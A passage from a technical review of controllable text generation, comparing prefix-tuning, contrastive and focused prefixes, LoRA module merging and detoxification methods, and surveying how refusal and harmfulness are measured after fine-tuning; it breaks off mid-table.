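On WebNLG, full fine-tuning of T5-large scored 59.95 BLEU. With the model frozen, an ordinary prefix scored 61.73 and a prefix with category labels scored 61.94, so most of the improvement over full fine-tuning came from the ordinary prefix. The labels helped more on DART, where Clive and colleagues used the source of each example as the label and gained about 0.75 points over an ordinary prefix. However, BLEU measures task performance, and a model can score well without giving the user much control over style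 or tone.

### Scoring control, fluency and diversity

Experiments on steering an attribute such as positive sentiment usually have no reference text to compare outputs with. Researchers therefore run a classifier over the outputs and report either the share it labels with the target attribute or the average probability it gives that attribute. They also score fluency and diversity, because a model could get a perfect classifier score by repeating "wonderful".

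The usual fluency score is perplexity, which another language model $M$ calculates for a text $S$ of $|S|$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(S) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|S|}\ln p_M(S)\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a draw from 20 equally likely options. Lower perplexity is supposed to be better. Distinct-n measures diversity by dividing the number of distinct n-word sequences in the outputs by the total number of n-word sequences.

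Both low and high perplexity can be misleading about text quality. Repetitive text can have low perplexity because it is easy to predict. In the retest by Lorandi and Belz, CTRL had the best perplexity of any system on topic control (17.9), but only 8.5% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 59% to 89% for the other systems. Falcon 40B Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, had an average perplexity above 3,000 on sentiment control, which could mean that the text was bad or that the scoring model assigned low probability to good but unusual text.

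Lorandi and Belz therefore prefer a score called SLOR, which subtracts the probability that the words would have in isolation:

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\big(\ln p_M(S) - \ln p_u(S)\big).$$

Here $p_u(S)$ is the product of the tokens' individual frequencies, so a rare word lowers a text's score less. Falcon moved to the middle of the ranking under SLOR. CTRL remained first on topic control, so diversity still needs to be checked with SLOR.

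### Training prefixes against each other

Many attributes come in opposed sets. Ordinary prefix-tuning ignores this: it trains one prefix on positive reviews and another on negative reviews, each without reference to the other. Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, trained the prefixes together on a frozen GPT-2 medium. For a text $x$ with label $y$, their loss is

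$$\mathcal{L} = -\omega_1 \sum_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, y)\; -\; \omega_2 \log \frac{p(x \mid y)}{\sum_{y'} p(x \mid y')}.$$

The first term is the ordinary one and has a weight of 0.8. The second has a weight of 0.2 and is small only if the text is much more probable with the right prefix than with the others.

If a positive review has a log-probability of −40 with the positive prefix and −41 with the negative one, the second term is 0.31 before weighting. Training can reduce the term to 0.007 by lowering the log-probability with the negative prefix to −45, without changing the positive prefix. Each prefix therefore learns from the texts it should make less likely as well as from its own.

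| Task | GPT-2 alone | Ordinary prefix | Contrastive prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative sentiment | 43.8% | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| Positive sentiment | 56.2% | 75.5% | 83.3% |
| Four news topics | 25.0% | 85.5% | 91.6% |
| Fourteen encyclopedia topics | 7.2% | 56.5% | 90.3% |
| Toxicity (lower is better) | 57.4% | 51.7% | 21.7% |

The difference is largest for the fourteen topics and for toxicity. Qian and colleagues explain the toxicity result by saying that detoxification means avoiding certain words in certain contexts, which examples of acceptable text alone do not teach. Putting the written instruction "This is a non-toxic comment:" before each prompt did even worse than the ordinary prefix, raising toxicity to 62.3%.

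The contrastive prefix reduced toxicity but also made the text less fluent, raising perplexity from 37 for GPT-2 alone to 85. The other versions of the method show the same trade-off. With 1,000 labelled examples per attribute, toxicity was 31.1% and perplexity was 69. With only 24 examples, toxicity was 18.8% and perplexity was 95. Training without labels gave a toxicity of 17.6% and a perplexity of 100. I suspect some of the reduction comes from pushing the model away from its usual text in general, since it is odd for a method to detoxify better with 24 examples than with the full dataset.

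Qian and colleagues also ran GeDi, the decoding method that uses a second language model to reweight tokens. A classifier judged that about 96% of its outputs had the right sentiment, far more than for the contrastive prefixes. But its perplexity was above 100 for both sentiments, compared with around 14 for the prefixes. One of its negative continuations for a prompt about a book included "Conclusion conclusion: Out of context or lack of evidence organs" and ended in a long row of exclamation marks. Incoherent text like this can still be classified as negative because the classifier measures only sentiment.

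Human raters were less impressed when they compared outputs from four methods. They chose GeDi's as the best match for the target sentiment 21% of the time and the contrastive prefix's 34% of the time. For the writing quality of the sentiment outputs, they chose GPT-2 with a written guiding sentence 38% of the time, the contrastive prefix 22% and GeDi 16%, the lowest of the four. On news topics, they chose GeDi most often for relevance (49%) and the contrastive prefix most often for writing quality (54%).

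These ratings aren't a fair measure of GeDi in general, because the sentiment prompts averaged about 12 characters, whereas GeDi's developers had used prompts of at least 150. Agreement between the raters was also modest, at 0.39 for sentiment and 0.30 for topics, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

### Attributes that nobody asked for

Zhang and Song (2022), in *DisCup*, observe that ordinary prompt tuning tends to imitate features of the training text beyond the attribute the developer wants, which makes the prompt generalise poorly. For example, a prompt tuned on positive film reviews may steer the model towards writing about films as well as towards positive sentiment.

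Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation*. Their topic classifier labelled up to 98% of IMDb film reviews as science and technology, presumably because none of the usual news topics fits a film review. After they trained ordinary prefixes for sentiment on these reviews, the generated text scored 90.6% for the science topic and only 71.9% for the intended sentiment.

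To separate the two, they train a "specific" prefix on the texts with the wanted label and a "general" prefix on the whole dataset. The general prefix captures what all the texts have in common. At each step, the host runs once with each prefix and produces two sets of logits, $z^{\text{spec}}$ and $z^{\text{gen}}$, which they combine as

$$P(x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha z^{\text{spec}} - (\alpha - 1) z^{\text{gen}}\big).$$

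With $\alpha = 2$, a word such as "film" that has a logit of 5 under both prefixes keeps that logit. If "excellent" has a logit of 4 under the specific prefix and 2 under the general one, its combined logit is 6, which is now higher than that of "film". To protect fluency, the method is limited to tokens that were fairly likely under the specific prefix.

On sentiment, focused prefixes scored 80.3%, against 71.9% for ordinary prefixes and 78.7% for contrastive ones. Combining the focused and contrastive methods raised the score to 89.0%, with perplexity about the same as for ordinary prefixes. On topics, all the prefix methods scored within two points of each other. When Ma and colleagues subtracted the logits of plain GPT-2 instead of those from the general prefix, the sentiment score fell to 67.9%, below that of ordinary prefixes. The second run needed for the subtraction nearly doubled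 the time to generate a sample, from 1.3 to 2.5 seconds.

Even so, the method was far from removing the side effect, lowering the outputs' score for the unwanted topic only from 91% to about 85%.

Adapters can also steer attributes. Shi, Cai and Yang (2024), in *LiFi*, train a separate set of adapters for each attribute in a frozen GPT-2 medium. They use a classifier's raw scores instead of positive or negative labels, so a lukewarm review counts as less positive than an enthusiastic one. The classifier can also score unlabelled text, which gives them far more training data.

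Shi and colleagues tested whether LiFi's adapters could produce positive continuations from negative prompts. The adapters did so 88.4% of the time, compared with 26.9% for DisCup's trained prompt. Part of this gap may come from the extra data, since LiFi had 50,000 additional reviews and its results improved steadily as the researchers used more of them.

In the sample outputs, LiFi sometimes got these scores by turning the text into a film review. Given the opening "The worst of it all", it continued with "an imaginative and sometimes beautiful romantic comedy". Another prompt described the start of an incredible journey, and LiFi turned it into a complaint about a film. The classifier that scored these outputs was trained on the sentiment of film reviews, so it was unlikely to penalise this. Human raters also preferred LiFi's sentiment control to that of CAT-PAW, a decoding method, by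 66% to 21%, so the improvement isn't only an artefact of the classifier.

Shi and colleagues say in their text that the added parameters amount to about 0.04% of the host model, but their size comparison lists a model 1.04 times as large as the host, an increase of 4%. In a further task, writing in the style of Chinese novel genres, control improved from 74.9% to 77.0% and perplexity rose from 23.0 to 23.8 when they raised the adapters' share from about 4% to 17%. They suggest that a larger module can move the output further from what the host would have written.

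Turning up the control setting on a LiFi module also raised perplexity, but only up to a point. The weights on the attributes' adapters always add up to one, so once nearly all the weight is on the target attribute, a higher setting has almost no further effect. Subtraction methods don't have this limit.

These side effects matter more for safety than the control scores do, because they are direct evidence that a small module on a frozen model can carry over unlabelled properties of its training data. In these experiments the property was the topic, film, which is easy to spot. A tendency to comply with every request would be harder to notice, because sentiment and topic classifiers would not detect it.

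### Subtracting a model trained on toxic text

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, use a module as a warning. Their method, DetoxiGen, trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments. With this prompt attached, the frozen host predicts how a toxic text would continue. The same host without the prompt does the actual writing, and the decoding rule moves it away from the toxic prediction:

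$$P = P_{\text{host}} + \alpha\,(P_{\text{host}} - P_{\text{toxic}}).$$

The method sets negative results to zero and results above one to one, then rescales them all to add up to one. Like focused prefixes, it limits the choice to tokens that are already plausible under the writing model.

Niu and colleagues chose $\alpha = 5$, which makes the rule $6P_{\text{host}} - 5P_{\text{toxic}}$. A token therefore gets zero probability if the toxic prompt makes it more than 1.2 times as likely as the host does. Suppose the host gives an insult a probability of 5% and the toxic prompt raises this to 7%. The result is 30% minus 35%, which is negative and so becomes zero. A neutral word with 10% from the host and 8% from the toxic prompt gets 60% minus 40%, or 20%, before rescaling.

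They tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. For each prompt, they generated 25 continuations and scored them with Perspective, a Google service that rates the toxicity of text.

| Method (GPT-2 large) | Average of the worst score per prompt | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.527 | 52.0% | 25.5 |
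| GeDi | 0.363 | 21.7% | 60.0 |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 12.8% | 32.4 |
| DetoxiGen | 0.254 | 11.5% | 27.5 |

DetoxiGen reduced toxicity the most, barely affected perplexity and left diversity unchanged. Its margin over DExperts was small on the share of prompts with a toxic continuation and clearer on the other two measures. On a separate set of prompts, raising $\alpha$ from 1 to 5 cut that share from 17.2% to 11.5%. Raising it further to 9 cut the share only to 10.8%, while perplexity kept rising.

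The method worked best when the same host generated the text and made the toxic prediction. Pairing hosts of different sizes worsened both toxicity and perplexity, and the subtraction helped less as the size difference grew. Niu and colleagues suggest that two predictions from the same weights are more compatible. Using one host also means the operator needs to hold only one copy of it and a small soft prompt in memory, though every token still requires a prediction from each version.

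DetoxiGen also shows that training very few parameters can change a model's tone. On GPT-2 large, its prompt consists of 100 vectors of 1,280 numbers, or 128,000 parameters, less than 0.02% of the host model's total. This was enough to produce toxic predictions that were accurate enough to subtract. The host's pretraining data included plenty of toxic text, so the prompt only had to bring out what the host had already learned, as the theory of prefixes would predict.

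### How far the scores depend on the test

Results for the same method can differ widely between papers. Shi and colleagues found that DExperts reached the target sentiment more than 90% of the time from neutral prompts, and Ma and colleagues reported 82%. When Lorandi and Belz ran it with its default settings, it scored 50.4%. Their test asked for positive and negative text equally often, so a system unaffected by the request would score about 50%. Shi and colleagues had searched for the strongest control that kept the text fluent, which may explain part of the gap, but a score this close to chance suggests that the control had no effect in Lorandi and Belz's test.

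In the retest, the prompt-based method Prior CTG had the highest average for both sentiment and topic. It uses prefix-tuning, then maps the prefixes into a space that is easier to work with. DisCup, also prompt-based, was second for sentiment.

| System, sentiment control | DistilBERT | T5 | DeBERTa | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| DisCup | 92.9% | 92.5% | 89.1% | 91.5% |
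| GeDi | 95.0% | 97.6% | 81.0% | 91.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, written prompt | 90.6% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 90.7% |

The middle columns show scores from three classifiers on the same texts. GeDi scores highest on two of them but well behind Prior CTG on the third, so a paper that used only one classifier could have reported either method as the best. On a benchmark of reviews with known labels, the third classifier caught only 73% of the cases it should have (its recall), which may partly explain GeDi's low score on it.

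The last row shows an instruction-tuned model given only a written request, with no examples or trained module. It scored within two points of the best prefix on sentiment. On topics, it scored 55.6%, far behind Prior CTG's 84.3%. However, all three topic classifiers were trained on the same collection of news stories, which may favour systems that write in a news style.

Instruction-tuned models have therefore made some of these modules less necessary for simple attributes. A developer may still want one for an attribute that is hard to control with a written prompt, such as exact length.

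### LoRA and full fine-tuning on instruction-tuned hosts

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a more recent comparison in *Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, using CoDI-Eval. The benchmark gives a model written instructions for six tasks: producing text with a given sentiment, a given topic, both together, a given length, or given keywords, and producing text that isn't toxic. Classifiers check sentiment and topic, fixed rules check length and keywords, and Perspective checks toxicity. Because the benchmark has no training data, they had GPT-4 write 71,320 examples across the six tasks.

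The study mainly tested a method that combines several LoRA modules, but its baselines are more useful here. It compared five instruction-tuned models without further training, with ordinary LoRA and with full fine-tuning. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, average accuracy was 73.16% without further training, 80.62% with LoRA and 81.54% with full fine-tuning. LoRA achieved about nine tenths of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

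The gains were largest on the attributes where the host model had been weakest. LoRA raised accuracy from 50.1% to 62.6% on length and from 58.5% to 72.1% on keywords. Topic accuracy was already 91.2% and rose only to 93.6%. Full fine-tuning was slightly better than LoRA on keywords and clearly better on sentiment (93.7% against 91.0%), but no better on length.

Neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning was consistently better across the five models. Full fine-tuning had the higher average on three, the two were level on Llama-3.1-8B, and LoRA was ahead by 1.5 points on Llama-3.1-70B. Training also made some skills worse. On Gemma-2-9B, for example, accuracy on length fell from 53.9% to 50.7% with LoRA and to 50.6% with full fine-tuning.

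The detoxification scores are a rare safety-related measure in work on controlled generation.

| Instruction-tuned host | Untouched | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 90.87 | 90.86 | 90.69 |
| Qwen2-72B | 93.21 | 90.92 | 90.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.55 | 91.55 | 90.84 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.08 | 90.64 | 90.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.49 | 81.67 | 85.66 |

LoRA lowered Qwen2-72B's score by 2.3 points and raised Gemma-2-9B's by 9.2. With 4,060 test prompts, sampling noise in each score should be around 0.4 points, so it probably doesn't explain either change. But Zhu and colleagues give one score per setting, and a second training run might produce different scores.

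Before training, the five host models scored between 72 and 93. Afterwards, four scored between 90.6 and 91.6, whichever method Zhu and colleagues used. A model that started above that range fell to it, and those that started below rose. On Qwen2-72B, full fine-tuning and LoRA ended up 0.12 points apart. The simplest explanation is that training moved each model towards the style of the GPT-4 examples, and that the data mattered more than whether the weights were frozen.

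The training set also included 11,753 examples of the detoxification task itself, so this case differs from benign fine-tuning on data unrelated to safety. Qwen2-72B still became slightly more toxic. The number of detoxification examples may not matter much, at least for a model that already scores well. When Zhu and colleagues cut them to 1,000 for Qwen2-7B, and also cut the data for two other tasks, its LoRA score was still 90.58.

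To test whether a tuned model keeps what it has learned, they also trained Qwen2-7B on combined sentiment and topic control, then on a sequence of new tasks. Performance on the first task fell significantly with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Freezing the host model protects its weights, but a module that continues training can lose skills it learned earlier.

### Low toxicity and refusal are different behaviours

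Perspective rates only the wording of a text, so the detoxification scores don't measure refusal. A polite answer that helps with fraud gets a low toxicity score, as does a polite refusal. The rise in Gemma's score and the fall in Qwen2-72B's therefore don't show whether either model refuses more or fewer harmful requests.

The two measures could even move in opposite directions. If training on polite, helpful answers made a model's language cleaner but also made it more likely to answer any request, the model would do better on a toxicity test and be less safe on a test with harmful requests.

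Qian and Yan (2023), in *Language Model Detoxification in Dialogue with Contextualized Stance Control*, describe a similar gap in conversation. The reply "I completely agree" contains no offensive words, but it becomes offensive when the user has just insulted an ethnic group. A model can therefore pass a test that checks only the wording of its replies and still endorse offensive statements by the user.

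The method adds a step to prefix-tuning. The frozen language model uses a trained prefix and the user's message to produce a second prefix, which controls whether the reply may support the message. The method then adds this second prefix to a fixed prefix for low toxicity. Extra loss terms push the second prefix to differ between offensive and inoffensive messages, so the model can still agree with inoffensive ones. In tests on DialoGPT, a dialogue model trained on Reddit conversations, the method reduced the model's support for offensive messages while keeping its own toxicity low.

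Refusal depends on the input in the same way. A model should refuse some requests and answer others, whereas sentiment and toxicity control target the same attribute whatever the prompt. A good score for a fixed attribute is therefore little evidence of whether the model still distinguishes between requests. Zhu and colleagues' design includes the comparisons needed to test this, but none of CoDI-Eval's six tasks measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

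## Experiments on combining several control modules

Two sentiments and four topics make eight combinations. A developer could train one module for each combination, or train six modules for the separate attributes and combine a sentiment module with a topic module when needed. Adding a fifth topic would then take one new module instead of two. Training data for separate modules is also easier to find, because film reviews come with sentiment labels and news articles with topic labels, but few texts have both. However, each module is trained separately, so it may not work as intended alongside another.

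### Joined prefixes and overlapping attributes

The simplest way to combine two prefixes is to put one after the other. Each then receives less attention than it would alone, because attention is split between both prefixes and the text. If all positions have equal scores and the text is 20 tokens long, a 20-position prefix receives half of the attention on its own, but a third when combined with another of the same length.

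Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributional Lens for Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation*, tested joint control of sentiment, topic and toxicity. Contrastive prefixes joined end to end averaged 77.2% over the three attributes, and a semi-supervised version averaged 81.3%. Individual attributes scored much lower in some combinations. For positive business text, the semi-supervised prefixes scored 41.7% on business, compared with 93.5% for business alone. For positive sports text, the topic score was still 78.5%, but the sentiment score fell from 90.6% to 41.8%.

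Gu and colleagues attribute the problem to averaging. Each prefix steers the host model towards the centre of the texts with its attribute, and combining prefixes steers it towards a point between the centres, where there may be no texts with both attributes. For example, suppose every text is a point on a line. Of 100 sports texts, 90 are at 0 and 10 are at 8, so their centre is 0.8. Of 100 positive texts, 90 are at 4 and 10 are at 8, so their centre is 4.4. The midpoint of the two centres is 2.6, where there are no texts, while the positive sports texts are all at 8.

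Their method searches for the overlap instead. An encoder maps the training texts to points, and the search starts from points close to all the wanted attributes. At each step, it finds the $K$ nearest texts with each attribute and moves to the average of their points. A small network then turns the final point into a prefix for the frozen language model. In the example, a search that starts near 8 with $K = 10$ stays there, while one with $K = 100$ goes to 2.6.

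The method averaged 87.4% with $K = 200$ and 75.5% with $K = 5{,}000$, where it amounts to using the midpoint of the centres. Only the search changed, so this comparison is good evidence for their explanation. For positive business text, the method scored 87.6% on sentiment and 91.7% on topic.

Some attributes still conflicted. The method was always set to produce non-toxic text, and its non-toxicity score was 94% to 98% with positive sentiment. With negative sentiment, the score was 80% to 84% for three of the four topics. Testing only the positive combinations would not have revealed this drop.

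However, the encoder and the network that produces the prefixes learn from all the attributes together. The method needs no texts labelled with several attributes, but it doesn't show that independently trained modules can be combined.

### Mixing LoRA modules with a gate

The gated method of Zhu and colleagues has the same limitation. It places several LoRA modules beside each feed-forward block and adds a weighted mixture of their outputs:

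$$h = f_{\text{FFN}}(x) + \frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i B_iA_ix, \qquad \omega = \mathrm{softmax}(G(D)).$$

Here $D$ is a label for the type of task, such as sentiment or length, and $G$ is a small trained network called the gate. The weights $\omega_i$ add up to one. Since the gate receives only the label, the mixture for each task is the same low-rank update for every text.

On the instruction-tuned Qwen2-7B, this method averaged 82.78% on the CoDI-Eval tasks, about two points above ordinary LoRA and one above full fine-tuning. On joint control of sentiment and topic, it scored 77.2%, compared with 73.6% for LoRA and 75.6% for full fine-tuning. On Llama-3.1-70B, however, it scored lower than LoRA on the joint task, 73.2% to 74.8%.

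Zhu and colleagues train the modules and the gate together, and add loss terms that pull the different tasks' centres together and push competing attributes apart. Their comparison with ordinary LoRA therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

### Three rules for joining separate modules

Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *Output Composability of QLoRA PEFT Modules for Plug-and-Play Attribute-Controlled Text Generation*, test modules that really were trained apart, with no further training after joining. They use QLoRA, which is LoRA on a host stored in 4-bit numbers. Their first rule, output summing, adds the full contribution of all $N$ modules:

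$$h = W_0x + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}B_iA_ix.$$

Output averaging divides that contribution by $N$:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\alpha_i}{r_i}B_iA_ix.$$

Weight averaging, as they implemented it, averages the two thin matrices separately and then multiplies the averages:

$$h = W_0x + \frac{\alpha}{r}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}B_i\right)\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\right)x.$$

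The formula in the main text of their paper averages the products $B_iA_i$, but according to an appendix, the code averages the factors $B_i$ and $A_i$ separately. Averaging the products would be identical to output averaging when every module has the same scaling factor, as in their experiments.

Single numbers show why this matters. Let one module have the factors $(1, 1)$ and another $(-1, -1)$. Both products are 1, so both modules do exactly the same thing. Summing their outputs gives 2 and averaging them gives 1. But each factor averages to 0, so weight averaging gives 0 and both modules disappear. Multiplying out the averages shows the cause:

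$$\tfrac{1}{4}\big(1\cdot1 + (-1)(-1) + 1\cdot(-1) + (-1)\cdot1\big) = 0.$$

The last two terms are cross-terms, each pairing a factor from one module with a factor from the other. According to the appendix, these paired factors were never trained together, and weight averaging divides by $N^2$ instead of $N$. With three modules and negligible cross-terms, the combined update would be a ninth as strong as the sum of the modules' updates.

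### What the joined modules could control

Lorandi and Belz added control modules to the raw pretrained versions of Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained a rank-64 module on each of five datasets: Yelp, IMDb and SST-2 for sentiment, and AG News and DBpedia for topic. They also trained one module on the combined sentiment data and one on the combined topic data, and repeated everything with three random seeds. Each prompt contained a label for the desired attribute and up to five opening words, or a whole image caption in one of the tests. The scores below are percentages averaged over three classifiers and over test prompts from the training datasets and other sources.

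| Modules attached | Sentiment: Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral | Topic: Llama 3 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.93 | 58.32 | 57.54 | 45.47 | 45.86 | 44.14 |
| Best single module | 85.11 | 86.68 | 84.33 | 68.53 | 67.85 | 69.05 |
| One module, combined data | 82.99 | 84.75 | 78.28 | 62.76 | 65.08 | 64.64 |
| Outputs summed | 85.66 | 87.35 | 83.06 | 63.61 | 63.41 | 65.46 |
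| Outputs averaged | 81.04 | 79.79 | 81.31 | 60.97 | 58.85 | 58.01 |
| Weights averaged | 80.29 | 81.48 | 79.19 | 53.90 | 52.59 | 53.58 |

The last three rows show the results of joining three modules for sentiment and two for topic. Summing was the best joining rule on every host. On sentiment, it also beat the single module trained on all the data, but it beat the best separate module by less than a point on the Llama hosts and did worse than it on Mistral. On topic, the AG News module alone scored 3.6 to 4.9 points higher than the sum.

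Lorandi and Belz emphasise another comparison, in which the sum of three sentiment modules outperformed the module trained on the test set's own dataset in seven of nine cases. The summed modules averaged 93.33%, compared with 91.44% for the single modules. The individual gains are uncertain because each of these test sets had only 100 prompts and scores often varied by one to four points between seeds.

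Some of the weight-averaging results also look wrong. Combining IMDb with SST-2 gave the same scores as combining Yelp with SST-2 on five of the six sentiment tests, on all three hosts. Two different pairs of modules are very unlikely to match this closely, so one set of scores may be a copy of the other. The table is unaffected because its results come from combining all three modules.

Joint control of sentiment and topic, which required both attributes to be right, was much weaker. Untuned Llama 3 8B scored 19.22%. Summing the modules trained on the combined sentiment and combined topic data raised this to 23.85%, but the sentiment module alone scored 25.66%. A model that always got the sentiment right and matched one of the four topics by chance would score 25%, so the joined modules showed little sign of controlling both. Combining modules was slightly better than using one alone on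 Llama 3.1 8B, where summing scored 26.76% against 26.44% for the sentiment module, and on Mistral, where weight averaging scored 26.24% against 26.06% for the topic module.

The joined modules did better when the prompt asked for only one attribute than when it asked for both. On 35 short prompts, the summed pair on Llama 3 8B scored 87.62% for sentiment and 62.46% for topic. If the two kinds of control worked independently, about 55% of the texts should have had both attributes when the prompt asked for both, but only 35.60% did, possibly because neither module was trained on prompts with two labels.

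Evidence from public modules is also discouraging for plug-and-play use. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) merged modules from a pool of nearly 1,000 user-made LoRAs for the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. Merging with tuned weights performed better than the original Llama model, but little better than training a new LoRA on the data used to tune those weights.

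### Is summing better, or just stronger?

Summing the outputs of $N$ modules produces an update $N$ times as large as averaging them, so comparing the two rules compares two strengths of the same mixture. If three modules were identical, averaging would reproduce the original module and summing would triple its effect. Summing could then score higher on sentiment because its update is larger, without combining different controls.

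Three summed sentiment modules also beat every pair on all three hosts, but the third module adds both strength and training data. To separate these two effects, Lorandi and Belz would have had to test summed, averaged and single modules over the same range of strengths.

Differences in the size of the modules' updates may matter too. On Mistral, all three runs of the combined sentiment module used a learning rate of 0.000005, while two of the three topic runs used 0.0002, 40 times as high. A higher rate usually produces a larger update. When the modules were summed, sentiment control on the short prompts was 59.84%, below the untuned host's 62.86%, while topic control was 63.33%, close to the topic module's own 67.54%. On Llama 3 8B, where every run of both modules used the lower rate, the sum kept all of the sentiment control and most of the topic control. This suggests that a larger update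 can override a smaller one, although learning rate is only a rough guide to update size.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, remove this confound by rescaling all their LoRA updates to the same size. They then compare the joined model's next-token probabilities with a prediction that assumes the two modules' effects on the logits simply add up:

$$\ell_{\text{add}} = \ell_a + \ell_b - \ell_0,$$

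where $\ell_a$ and $\ell_b$ are the logits with one module attached and $\ell_0$ are the host's. Their interference score is the gap between the actual and predicted probabilities, as a share of the joined model's total change from the host.

On the raw Qwen2.5-1.5B, a code module interfered more with a module trained on safe responses than with a maths module. The difference was 6.0 points on code prompts but 0.1 on maths prompts, so interference depends on the prompts as well as the modules. It also depends on the prompt format, since on one set of public code prompts the difference was 6.9 points in the original format and 0.3 in the template used for training. Lorandi and Belz tested their modules in the training format, which may have hidden some interference.

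The strength of the added updates can also determine whether a merge damages an instruction-tuned model. In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public LoRA modules into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Naive merging lowered its score by 10.5 points on a maths test and 18.3 on a coding test. Adding the updates at half strength kept both scores within one standard error of the original model's.

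### Refusal after merging

Lorandi and Belz used raw pretrained hosts, so their results provide no evidence about refusal. More recent studies of instruction-tuned hosts provide some. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged a benign maths LoRA module into three such hosts at five strengths, from 0.2 to 1, and sent each model 400 harmful requests. They counted a reply as harmful only if two judge models agreed.

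Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful replies to 20% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 17%. Both rates fell at every strength, to as low as 9% and 7%. Ma and colleagues attribute most of this fall to the way the judges scored copyright requests, so it isn't good evidence that maths training made the models safer. Mistral-7B's rate started at 48% and rose to at least 51% at every strength. Ma and colleagues suggest that its weaker safety training was easier to disturb.

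The type of benign data also mattered. On Qwen, the rate with a code module was 24%, and its difference from the host's rate could be sampling noise. A module trained on Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, raised the rate to 28%, which is harder to explain by chance.

Ma and colleagues merged one module at a time, so they tested the effect of module strength but not of combining modules. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) comes closest to testing combination. It reports an average harmfulness rate of 0% for ten pairwise merges of task-specific models, at two sizes of Llama 2. This is reassuring for plain harmful requests to those Llama 2 models, though their refusal margin could have narrowed without raising the rate above zero.

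Merging can also weaken refusal that comes from one of the merged models. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) found that when one model was a safety expert, simple averaging preserved far less refusal than a merging rule that trims small updates.

Testing each module separately would not show that a combination is safe. Suppose a request has a refusal margin of 2 logits, as in the earlier example, and each of three modules lowers that margin by 1 logit. Any one module alone reduces the chance of refusal from 88% to 73%. If the shifts are additive, averaging the three outputs also gives 73%, but summing them gives 27%. A developer who follows Lorandi and Belz's advice to sum would therefore need to test refusal on the combined model, at the strength users will get.

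## Studies of how safety is measured after fine-tuning

Researchers test refusal by sending a model harmful requests and having a judge label each reply. The harmfulness rate is the share of replies labelled unsafe. This rate depends on the requests, the judge, the sampling settings and the random seed used in training. Each of these can change the rate by several percentage points, often as much as benign fine-tuning changes it.

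### Four sets of prompts

Qi and colleagues built the test set now known as HEx-PHI from the uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. It has 330 requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that score 5. If a reply's score rises from 2 to 4, the average score rises but the harmfulness rate doesn't change.

In *SORRY-Bench*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found that earlier test sets had far more requests about some topics, such as fraud, than about others, such as self-harm. Their own set has ten requests in each of 44 categories, which range from harassment to unqualified legal advice. It tests whether a model fulfils each request by giving substantial content that directly helps with it. A reply that apologises and then gives such content counts as fulfilment, and a nonsensical reply counts as refusal.

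In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) judge the question and answer together across 14 categories of harm, so a reply that neutralises the risk in a harmful question counts as safe. People rated helpfulness separately, because detailed instructions for making a drug are both helpful and harmful. Crowdworkers agreed on the safe or unsafe label 81.68% of the time, so even human labels are often open to dispute.

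*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe counterparts. One pair contrasts killing a Python process with killing a person. With its original system prompt (standing instructions before the conversation), the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Without the system prompt, it fully refused 14% and partly refused 15.6%. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) contains 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts of the same kind.

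### What judges measure, and how well

A model can comply with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One fine-tuned model replied with a vague remark about the economy, and another gave a list of insults. The SORRY-Bench judge counted both as fulfilment, but Perspective rated the toxicity of the first reply at 0.04 and the second at 0.90.

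Other judges test for harmful content. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced a language model that Meta trained to classify prompts and replies by a list of risks. Vishnubhotla and colleagues used a later version alongside the SORRY-Bench judge to assess models trained on Alpaca. For all four hosts, the compliance rate was generally higher than the harmfulness rate, so some compliant replies were safe.

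Xie and colleagues compared judges with human labels of fulfilment and refusal. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance.

| Judge | Kappa | Refusals recognised | Fulfilments recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
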